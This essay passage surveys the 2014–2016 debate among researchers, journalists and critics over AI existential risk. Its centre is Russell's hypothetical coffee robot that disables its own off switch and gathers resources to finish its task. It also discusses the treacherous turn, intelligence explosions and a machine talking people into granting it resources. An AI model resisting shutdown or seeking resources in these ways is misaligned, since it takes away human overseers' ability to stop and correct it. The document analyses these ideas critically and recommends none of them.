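Russell had made the argument in November 2014 in Edge's discussion *The Myth Of AI*, which began with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and prompted Muehlhauser's reply. Russell said he was worried about a machine's ability to make good decisions, not its consciousness. He argued that the objective people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and gather resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". He added, as anyone who works on optimisation would recognise, that if an objective mentions only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The coffee robot's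 score leaves out the carpet, the cat and the electricity bill, so the robot would sacrifice any of them for a slightly better chance of coffee.

The argument does assume that the robot in the example chooses by predicting consequences, and that its picture of the world includes switches and people. A Roomba has no such picture, so the argument does not apply to it. Brooks therefore has a serious objection even without the word "evil", because he thought nobody knew how to give a machine such a picture. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common-sense knowledge in millions of logical sentences without producing a system that had even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks also did not expect faster computers to help much. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got one to land on a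 branch as a bird does, and the group succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. He guessed that with spectacular luck the field might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

This objection is that the dangerous machine would be hard to build, which is no reason to think it would be safe once built. Brooks was also surer of the difficulty than his evidence justified. He wrote that the work would most likely take centuries, but a few paragraphs later he cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows".

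Brooks thought a successfully malevolent machine would also need dexterous hands or tools, and Lanier based his case on physical equipment. He asked his audience to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones killing people at random, sent either by disaffected teenagers or by an AI program. He argued that the danger is the same in both cases, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. Muehlhauser replied that this was like crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its actuators and not to its intelligence. Lanier was right that controls on drones would help against either sender. But the danger is the same only if the AI is no better than the teenagers at getting round those controls, and Bostrom was writing about a machine that would be much better.

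### Whether a dangerous drive has to be built in

In 2016 LeCun answered a question about existential risk on Quora (reported in City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). He wrote that people fall into a "complete fallacy" because the only intelligent beings they have met are other humans. He argued that the will to dominate is human, "and only for certain humans", and that a machine would be violent or jealous only if somebody explicitly made it so. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador later argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct.

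Several of the Edge essayists agreed with him. Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, saw no danger of household robots forming a union, because computers lack the human needs that real servants have. Joscha Bach traced the desire for power and self-preservation to primate evolution, and expected artificial minds to start with the motives of whichever organisations used them. This did not reassure him much, since he also expected every large company and government to adopt such machines or be driven out of existence by those that did.

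Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot and then turned to studying the brain, thought the technology was close, so he could not fall back on the distance of the danger as Ng and Brooks could if their other arguments failed. At an event in December 2014 he said that his effort to reverse engineer the neocortex would be finished in less than five years, according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014). He still held that AI was not inherently dangerous and that the thing to fear was the ability to self-replicate. He returned to self-replication in a 2015 article, to which Muehlhauser replied. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes an older remark of his that no intelligent machine will "wake up" one day and decide to enslave its creators.

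If a "drive" means a feeling, LeCun and Hawkins were right, and hardly anyone disagreed. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same point in the Edge discussion, and Muehlhauser replied that he was glad Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis. But the coffee robot disables its off switch without having any feelings. Russell never supposed that anyone would build in a will to dominate, so saying that nobody would does not rebut his argument.

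LeCun's Quora answer contained a better argument. He wrote that people would have to be "very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat, and he rejected the view that they would have to be very smart to prevent it. An engineer who had followed the coffee example closely could likewise argue that nobody would sell a robot whose score depended only on coffee. The makers would add a penalty for touching the switch, limit what the robot could reach, and test it before releasing it.

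Russell also thought the problem could be solved, and he sketched a solution in his magazine article. The robot's purpose should be to satisfy human values, but it should start out unsure what those are and learn about them by watching what people choose. Suppose the robot assigns a 90 per cent chance to its errand pleasing its owner, an outcome worth 1, and a 10 per cent chance to the errand doing something the owner hates, such as scalding the cat, an outcome worth −2. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop it in the bad case, which is then worth 0, so the expected value is 0.9 and the robot does better by keeping the switch. This result depends on the owner noticing the trouble in time and pressing the switch for good reasons, and Russell admitted that real people are irrational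 and inconsistent, and that some are "just plain evil".

Apart from the misreading, LeCun and Russell disagreed about how hard the job is. LeCun thought ordinary engineering sense would be enough, while Russell called the problem "feasible but not easy" and wanted research on it. Russell also gave evidence for LeCun's side. He wrote that if one badly designed household robot cooks the cat for dinner, the whole industry will be out of business, so manufacturers have every incentive to get human values right. Joshua Bongard, another Edge essayist, thought the danger would depend on how much leeway people gave machines in pursuing their goals, which people can choose.

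Other computer scientists doubted that designers have so much control. Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan pointed out that programmers understand each step a machine takes, but the machine takes billions of steps and behaves in ways that are not evident from the program. Daniel Hillis compared thinking machines to governments and corporations. People designed those institutions to serve the common good, he argued, but the institutions "developed goals of their own".

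Patches might not be enough, because a robot penalized for touching the switch could still lock the kitchen door or set off when everyone is asleep. The owner of a coffee robot would notice this and the maker would add another rule, so LeCun was probably right about machines like that. But his confidence depends on mistakes showing up while they still do little harm. Bostrom's treacherous turn would prevent that, and LeCun gave no reason to rule it out.

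As a fallback, he proposed building another AI whose only job was to destroy the dangerous one. He wrote that the specialist would win if both had equal computing resources, "just like a tiger a shark or a virus" can kill a more intelligent human. A shark can kill a swimmer, but humans as a species are a far greater threat to sharks than the reverse. The plan also works only if somebody notices that the first machine is dangerous before it gains the larger share of the computers, and knows that the second machine is safe.

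Alexander Wissner-Gross accepted the instrumental reasoning but drew an optimistic conclusion. He argued in his Edge essay that intelligent machines would try to keep their options open, so they would avoid destructive acts, which are hard to reverse, and would try to understand people in order to work with them. This is a fair point about machines that still need human help, but it is less reassuring if they stop needing it. Wissner-Gross himself suggested designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom of action rather than their own.

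Ten years later the field was still split on these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, and found two clusters of opinion, AI as "controllable tool" and AI as "uncontrollable agent". Of those who answered, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. The word "spontaneously" does not fit the coffee robot, whose behaviour is a product of planning.

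Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the term. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concluded that safety advocates should begin by explaining their concepts. He may be right, but people who see no danger also have little reason to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether unfamiliarity causes the lack of worry or results from it. Only about one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

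### What an intelligence explosion requires

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. A system that can improve itself a little does not necessarily set one off, because that depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a 40,000-word paper on this question in 2013. *New report*, a forum post announcing the paper, states the question as whether the process would "die out or blow up".

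Suppose each unit of improvement lets the system find *k* more units in the next round. If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and their total approaches 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing without limit, at least until something else changes. How fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes. With *k* at 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds, which is about a week if a round takes a day and about seven years if it takes a year.

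Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the main deep learning groups, made this objection in January 2016, when an interviewer asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control (Knight 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*). "It's not how AI is built these days," he replied. A learning system works slowly through millions of examples and improves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". For example, a network that gets better at spotting pedestrians does not get better at designing networks. Bengio also did not believe in the lone inventor with an amazing idea in a garage, a story he said journalists liked to tell.

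This was a correct description of the AI of 2016 by somebody who knew the field. It doesn't settle Good's question, because Good started from a machine that could already do everything a human designer does. Such a machine would improve AI the way Bengio did, by having ideas and testing them. Bengio did not say that building one was impossible, but he listed what was missing, including the ability to learn without human labelling and a real understanding of language. He agreed that people "ought to be talking about" the eventual consequences, though he worried more about misuse.

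Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz made a more general objection in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), an article mostly about nearer risks. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A computer that finds the best setting for a row of on-off switches by trying every combination must check two combinations for one switch, four for two, and about a billion for thirty. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more switches in the same time. If designing a better mind is a problem of this kind, each generation will need far more computation to design a slightly better successor, and *k* will fall below 1.

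Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell, used complexity theory in his Edge essay to argue that Good "fetishizes" intelligence. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind like his running a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

Both arguments show that a superintelligence could not do everything, but Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that is much better than people at the things that decide who controls the future. The limits from complexity theory apply to people too, and humans came to dominate gorillas without solving any problem that is intractable under the theory. The switches example also assumes that the computer has to try every setting, while in practice researchers look for structure in the problem that lets them skip most of the work. Dietterich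 and Horvitz qualified their point, noting that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply and allowing that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

Dietterich had been more specific in his own Edge essay, where he split an intelligence explosion into four steps that a system must repeat. First, it runs experiments on the world. Second, it discovers from them new simplifying structures that get round the intractability of reasoning. Third, it designs and builds new computing mechanisms and algorithms. Fourth, it gives them the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it.

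Dietterich's scheme shows where each objection applies. The objection from complexity theory concerns the search for simplifying structures, which may run out. Bengio's point was that learning systems did not design new algorithms. Hawkins, who feared self-replication and not intelligence, was worried about the same step as Dietterich, in which a system reproduces. Because that step depends on permission as much as ability, Dietterich could propose limiting the resources that an automated designer may give its creations. He wrote that engineers already do this every day when they test new devices. He dismissed as good science fiction the idea that a "devious" system might talk people into giving it more resources. But if Bach was right about competition among companies and governments, some of them will relax their limits without being deceived, because the results are useful.

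The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and its AI system races ahead of the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, counts him among the best-informed critics of this idea. An explosion could instead take place across thousands of laboratories that copied from one another, in which case no single machine would get the decisive lead that Bostrom described.

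These are serious objections to Bostrom's argument that the danger would be sudden, but they are much weaker against his argument about goals. The coffee robot would disable its off switch whether it became intelligent overnight or over forty years. A slow rise would have the large advantage of giving people time to find and correct such behaviour, but they would still have to correct it. Dietterich and Horvitz added that an autonomous system in charge of weapons or financial markets would not need to be "particularly intelligent" to be dangerous.

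### How the concerned side classified its critics

By the summer of 2015, people who took the warnings seriously had answered so many critics that Muehlhauser (2015) compiled an index, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. It describes the subject of each reply in a few bracketed words. The replies to Ng and LeCun are both labelled "Timelines, malevolence confusion", and Rob Bensinger's joint reply to Brooks and the philosopher John Searle is labelled "Narrow AI, timelines, malevolence confusion". For the reply to Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, Muehlhauser wrote "Consciousness confusion? Not sure." The reply to Etzioni is labelled "Timelines, convergent instrumental goals", and the reply to Hawkins "Self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, intelligence explosion, timelines".

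Of the nine replies that Muehlhauser wrote himself, six are labeled "Timelines," which is the topic of the argument. Five are labeled "Confusion," which means that the critic has misunderstood, and neither Hawkins nor Etzioni received that label.

Ng and Brooks both described the danger as evil or malevolent AI, which was not the danger in Bostrom's book. But their other arguments did not depend on that description. Brooks's essay still works without any mention of malevolence, because its main subject is how little machines understand of the world. Some readers on a forum for people concerned about AI risk recognized this. One commenter in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* found him "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he wrote, including that current projects were not dangerous. Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively does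 not mention malevolence.

In his reply to the Edge discussion, Muehlhauser wrote that some participants might be answering arguments they had heard from other people, and that they had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, which had been out for only a few months. The two words in brackets left out that caveat. In 2016 a reader commented that the list would be more helpful if organized by argument instead of by author.

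The label "anthropomorphic AI" on the reply to Hawkins is the most revealing, because each side thought the other was anthropomorphizing AI. LeCun believed that people feared AI because they imagined it with human ambitions. Muehlhauser, answering Pinker, agreed that a power-mad machine was "anthropomorphism" and said that it was not what worried him.

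## The objection that alarm damages the field

In 2013, before any of the warnings, LeCun asked journalists in a Google+ post to calm down about AI. Marcus (2014) quotes him in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* as saying that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype". LeCun was complaining about start-ups that boasted about their products, but his view that hype harms the field helps explain why some practitioners later objected to the warnings as bad publicity, whether or not they were true.

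### From wild claims to cuts

LeCun said the process starts when people make wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies. They get the money, their systems fall short of what the funders expected, and the backlash also hurts researchers who promised nothing. He said neural networks had already been through this twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, showed how large the gap could be between press coverage of AI and what programs could do. The New York Times had recently reported on machines that might see, listen and think. Marcus tested Deeply Moving, a Stanford program for judging whether a film review was favourable, on a review of *American Hustle*. The reviewer called the film sloppy and miscast but said it sent people out "on a cloud of rapture", and the program rated the review very negative. When his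 collaborator entered "This is not a book to be ignored", the program rated that negative too.

People may exaggerate how bad the early hype was. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, checked the original sources and found that the best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were often less extravagant than their reputation. It also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the field's earlier optimism. By 2014, then, AI professionals had long been in the habit of speaking cautiously, and Bostrom's and Musk's warnings went against that habit.

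A warning that AI could end the human race implies that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, so it can raise expectations much as a boast does. But LeCun's account fits such warnings only loosely, because the cycle he describes requires someone to pay for a promise and then see it broken. Bostrom was not selling anything, and no investor was going to lose money because superintelligence did not arrive.

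"What people in my field do worry about is the fear-mongering," Yoshua Bengio told Popular Science for its March 2015 article *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. He thought it might confuse the public and turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers like him. Such fear would keep money and students away from the start, whereas the hype LeCun described would first bring in too much money and then lead to a crash.

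### Frankenstein and the Luddites

Oren Etzioni worried more about restrictions. In a December 2014 essay, excerpted in University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he warned that unjustified fears could lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that might save lives. In a passage reposted in The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he traced these fears to people's dread of becoming irrelevant when machines take their jobs, and to a fear of mechanical men that dates back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Isaac Asimov called this the "Frankenstein Complex" in his robot stories. Etzioni was still warning about the danger of these fears eighteen months later, in Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), *Killer robots won't doom humanity–but our fears of AI might*.

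Even if the Frankenstein complex explains why films about robots sell tickets, it doesn't show that a particular fear is mistaken, because people can have deep psychological reasons for fearing something that is also dangerous. Etzioni's point about lost benefits has a similar gap, because it depends on the word "unjustified". Restrictions would lead to deaths and gain nothing if Bostrom was wrong, but some would be worth having despite the serious harm they caused if he was right. So nobody can say how much damage the alarm would do on balance without first deciding whether he was right, and the objection was supposed to avoid that question.

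Biology offered a precedent for restrictions. Quartz's *Ethics bots could soothe fears about AI taking control of humanity* reports that after biologists called for self-regulation, the US National Institutes of Health restricted its support for human cloning research for more than ten years. According to the article, nobody could restrict AI in this way because so many companies, universities and countries were already working on it. Still, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed a government agency to certify the safety of AI programs, and the White House held four workshops in 2016 at which regulation was a main topic.

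The best-known attack on the alarm came from a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which gives an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees in December 2015, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, among whom it named Musk and Hawking, and campaigners for a ban on killer robots. After a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) announced in January that the "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of the vote. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research.

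Musk was an odd winner, since even Atkinson found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much in advancing AI. Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) pointed out that he was co-chairing OpenAI, a new research company with a billion-dollar endowment. A year earlier the award had gone to the states that stopped Tesla, Musk's company, from selling its cars directly to customers. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a blog of the main American computing society, called the awards "dumb". The result shows what one pro-technology think tank believed, but a public vote among ten candidates is weak evidence of what engineers thought, and ITIF named no investor in its announcement whom the warnings had put off.

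### What the newspapers did with one letter

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference. The letter has four paragraphs and calls for "expanded research" to make AI robust and beneficial. It does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction", and "control" appears only in the term "control theory", an engineering discipline. Its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The fears about superintelligence were in one section of a longer research document attached to the letter.

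CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was nearly the opposite of the letter's call for more research. The BBC story was milder and quoted the letter correctly, but it ended with Hawking's remarks from the previous month about the end of the human race. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* described the aim as avoiding "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse", and a picture caption at IFLScience said leading thinkers were acting "to prevent the creation of terminators". Programmers who read the forum Slashdot learned of the letter through hypnosec's *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*, a headline close to CNET's. The rush to publish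 does not excuse all this, since the news agency AFP had published the more measured *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) by 12 January.

Max Tegmark, one of the letter's organisers, complained in an essay for Edge that the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" within a day. He added that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot carrying a gun.

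Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, opens *Rise of the Machines* (2015) with two of the "harrowing headlines" and calls the enslavement or destruction of humans by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". He describes the letter's signatories as high-profile scientists and entrepreneurs, although AI researchers also signed it, including LeCun, Bengio and the president of the AAAI. He does take some dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact and shut down. Preventing such failures was part of the research the letter called for, so Littman supported a good part of its programme while objecting to its publicity.

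Headlines also caused trouble for Littman's essay. His department announced it as a refutation in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), and Brown's alumni magazine gave its excerpt a title that suggests the opposite of what he argued.

Another reader, a blogger, went by the letter's text. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), he found it "neither alarmist nor reactionary" and noted that the leading figures of deep learning had signed it. He thought Gates, Hawking and Musk were right to be concerned, but that their fame led people to miss the subtler points. The AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter, including many of the association's fellows.

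Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was the angriest defence of the letter, and accused reporters of lying. Bart Selman, who had helped to write the letter, told the magazine that it was meant to calm the hysteria, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million for the institute's research grants and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The headlines had misreported the letter, but they described the worries of some of the people behind it more accurately.

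### Worried celebrities and calm experts

Two weeks later the same magazine, Popular Science, answered Gates with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The article contrasted him, Musk and Hawking with "genuine A.I. researchers", who struggle to make systems work at all, and reported that these researchers were not worried about superintelligence taking them by surprise. It relied on four of them: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the start-up Vicarious. All four are listed as signatories of the open letter, as are Musk, Hawking and Etzioni. They could sign it and still think superintelligence remote, because the letter does not mention superintelligence. But the article presented a dispute between celebrities and experts without indicating that people on both sides had endorsed the same letter. LeCun also partly defended Musk,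 calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons exaggerated "but also misinterpreted".

Fusion gave a similar account in its interview with Ng. In Splinter's text, the reporter, rather than Ng, described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" and imagined Ng "facepalming". The article also quoted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind in favour of an ethics board. In Fortune, Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015) likewise contrasted big names with scientists. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and quoted four sceptics.

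An article excerpted in Slate's *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014) warned that fear-mongering would deepen the "learned helplessness" of ordinary people who already found computers bewildering. It contrasted those who understood technology with everyone else. Slate also published a sober summary of the open letter by one of its signatories.

The press flattered engineers as the people who knew how the machines really worked and could tell everyone else to calm down, and some willingly took on the role. George told Popular Science that researchers had "an obligation to educate the public about the difference between Hollywood and reality". The University of Washington introduced Etzioni's essay as a refutation of Musk's and Hawking's "fear-mongering", much as Brown had done for Littman. An engineer who admitted to some worry risked sounding like Musk, and less competent than one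 who said he was unworried. This may be one reason the senior researchers Russell described kept their concern private, but nobody asked them why or counted how many stayed silent.

### The complaint that the speakers were outsiders

Practitioners made this complaint themselves. LeCun said that most people who asked him what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. When Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also voiced worries about AI in spring 2015, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called him another pioneer with "no connection to artificial intelligence" and accused him, Musk, Hawking and Gates of "poisoning the well".

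They had a point, because a reader who cannot judge a technical argument has to rely partly on who is making it, and success in building rockets or studying black holes is poor evidence that someone understands machine learning. The outsiders also made some technical claims, such as Hawking's that full AI would redesign itself ever faster. Selman answered this kind of claim in the Popular Science article about the letter, saying that people who had spent twenty or thirty years in the field understood the problem of complexity and scaling better than newcomers did.

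The complaint was wrong, however, about who was worried. Russell had co-written Hawking's first article. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* adds that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, called Russell's concerns "reasonable" in a Reddit AMA, and that Alan Turing had expected machines to take control at some stage. Tegmark reports that when somebody at the Puerto Rico conference mentioned the claim that AI worriers don't understand computers, the researchers there "laughed hard". They had accepted an invitation to a conference on AI safety, so their laughter does not show what the rest of the field thought.

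The complaint also treats every part of the argument as a matter for engineers. Engineers can best say what current software can do and which problems are blocking the next step. But anybody can check the arithmetic of the coffee robot, and experience building speech recognisers does not change the answer. Dafoe and Russell made a similar point after Etzioni polled fellows of the AAAI about when superintelligence would arrive. In their view, *Superintelligence* was influential because it explained the risk clearly, and Etzioni had not addressed that explanation. A strict rule against outsiders would also have excluded some of the critics, since Naam admitted that he was not an AI researcher and Atkinson ran a think tank.

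In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from October 2016, Etzioni asked whether people would rather trust "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood". Russell belonged to the first group and disagreed with him. Yet Etzioni agreed with Hawking, Musk and Gates that AI might spell doom over a thousand years. He noted that they always said "eventually" or "could", and said that this qualifier got "lost in translation". His complaint is about reporting and timing, and would apply equally to a warning from a computer scientist.

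### Whether the cuts came

No AI winter followed the warnings. By 2026 companies were spending far more on AI than they had in 2015. Interest and investment had also held up at the time. In January 2015, after half a year of Musk and Hawking in the headlines, Popular Science counted as many as 170 AI start-ups and called Silicon Valley "undeterred". OpenAI got its billion-dollar backing that December. When Etzioni's own institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a school science test, more than 780 teams entered.

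Students were not scared away either. A doctoral student at the University of California San Diego wrote in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* that more than 300 people had enrolled in each of two graduate courses on machine learning topics, and that Google searches for "machine learning" had risen nearly fivefold in five years. These scattered indicators do not show total investment or public grants, so a particular funder may have held back. They are still strong evidence against Bengio's fear that investors and students would turn away.

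LeCun's account of hype holds up better. It predicts a collapse only if the technology disappoints the people paying for it, and deep learning kept producing results they wanted. The field's growth therefore does not show that he was wrong about the effects of over-promising.

The warnings may even have brought money in. Musk's concern about AI led to his grants and his part in OpenAI, which did research on AI as well as on its safety. Etzioni thought that Google, Facebook and other companies had set up their Partnership on AI in 2016 in response to fears of a takeover, and he called it a very good idea. Nobody can know how much investors would have spent if Musk and Hawking had said nothing, so the growth in investment could have hidden a small loss, but a loss on the scale of the earlier AI winters would have been visible.

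Later events have supported the worry about restrictions more than the worry about money. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter asked for research but did not ask for new laws. In September 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures. A practitioner who suspected in 2015 that talk of extinction would lead to demands for a ban was right about that, though whether the ban would be a mistake depends on whether the danger is real.

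## What engineers said on Reddit, Hacker News and blogs

Between May 2014 and April 2015, LeCun, Michael Jordan, Geoffrey Hinton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ng each held an AMA on Reddit's machine learning forum, where anyone could question them. Most of the exchanges that bloggers later collected were about methods, code and careers. LeCun and Schmidhuber also answered questions about whether advanced AI threatened humanity, and both took the possibility more seriously than the calm experts whom journalists quoted.

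### LeCun before the headlines

LeCun held his AMA on 15 May 2014, two weeks after The Independent printed the article by Hawking and Russell and about two months before Bostrom's book came out. One user asked whether the "Friendly AI" effort led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which aimed to work out how to give AI goals that are safe for people, was premature or worth the time. LeCun replied that machines intelligent enough to be an existential risk were still "very, very far" off, so people had time to think. He added that it was "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

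Another user asked LeCun for his biggest hopes and fears. He said that AI would have a profound impact and that society needed rules for it, for example to protect privacy. But he expected the impact to come gradually and to be no more or less disruptive than that of indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet. This fits badly with his other answer, which mentioned nuclear technology, since plumbing has never been an existential risk. He may have had the AI of the next few decades in mind in this answer and much later machines in the other, though he didn't say so.

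Eight months later Popular Science presented LeCun as one of the researchers who knew better than Gates. The magazine was right that he thought the danger remote, but it left out "very seriously". By early 2016 he sounded more dismissive, in a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He said it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. But he labelled the post as not really serious, and he was mocking the idea of robots taking over "Terminator style", while the Reddit user had asked about a research effort. The two statements therefore differ more in tone than in content. His minimum of a few decades is also much shorter than Ng's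 hundreds of years.

*Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a digest by the machine learning blog FastML, leaves out both of his answers about risk but includes his advice on whom to believe. He suggested asking people who claim to have solved AGI what error rate they get on ImageNet or on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He thought the start-up Vicarious was "mostly hype" and that its principals had no particularly good track record. Popular Science, which relied on LeCun and both founders of Vicarious as experts, did not mention his low opinion of the founders.

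### Jordan, Hinton and the questions nobody recorded

Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected people in machine learning, held his AMA in September. He called it "a fun and engaging way to spend a morning" in a post excerpted in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Michael I. Jordan* (2014). He gave his opinion of superintelligence on 3 October in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. Gomes (2014) asked whether he would think more or less of somebody who believed in the singularity. Jordan said he luckily never met such people, because he lived in "an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". If he did meet one, he would set aside his academic role and enjoy the conversation like science fiction. He said that, as he understood it, the singularity was not an academic discipline, and that the people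 who wrote about it did not "produce algorithmic ideas" that helped anyone make progress.

That is a good reason for Jordan to leave the subject out of his research, but it is an odd test for a warning, because people who warn about a technology are not trying to advance it. Jordan gave his own warning in the same interview. He said that people were drawing conclusions from enormous datasets without working out how likely those conclusions were to be wrong, and he compared this to building thousands of bridges without any science, some of which would fall down. He predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years. Unlike Bostrom, who worried about systems that work very well towards the wrong goal, Jordan worried about systems that don't work reliably.

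Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, held his AMA in November. Neither *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (KDnuggets, 2014) nor *Geoff Hinton AMA* (KDnuggets, 2014) reports a question about risk. This is weak evidence that nobody asked one, since FastML left out LeCun's answers on the subject. But it does suggest that the people writing for machine learning students thought their readers were more interested in other topics.

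The digests do record how fast Hinton thought the field was moving. DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine had just learned a procedure for sorting, and he said this was the first time he had believed that deep learning would do real reasoning "in the not too distant future". He said he would be disappointed if, in five years, no program could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. A month earlier, Poggio had said that captioning a single image was at least twenty years away. But Hinton also told a questioner that he shared Jordan's feelings about the hype around deep learning.

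### Schmidhuber's ants

Jürgen Schmidhuber led a Swiss laboratory whose former students had gone on to DeepMind. His group had developed a kind of neural network that Google and Microsoft were using for speech and translation. He began his Reddit AMA on 4 March 2015 and kept answering questions for days. Asked about the threat from artificial superintelligence, he guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" that pursued their own goals. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes the question and his full reply.

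He called himself an optimist. He wrote that very clever AIs would mostly be interested in each other, just as politicians are interested in other politicians and goats in other goats. He added that people are much cleverer than ants and do not exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes". He also thought that robots would have little use for the Earth, because its oxygen rusts them and it receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. He thought the asteroid belt would suit them better.

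Another user reminded Schmidhuber that he had once called all attempts to guarantee that only provably friendly AIs exist "doomed". He had argued that once somebody published a practical recipe for a self-improving AI that could be given any goal, many users would give it goals that conflicted with other people's. The user asked whether he still believed this and, if so, whether it would be better to keep the recipe secret. Schmidhuber asked in return whether it would be better for just one person to have it. He added that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, because they want similar things.

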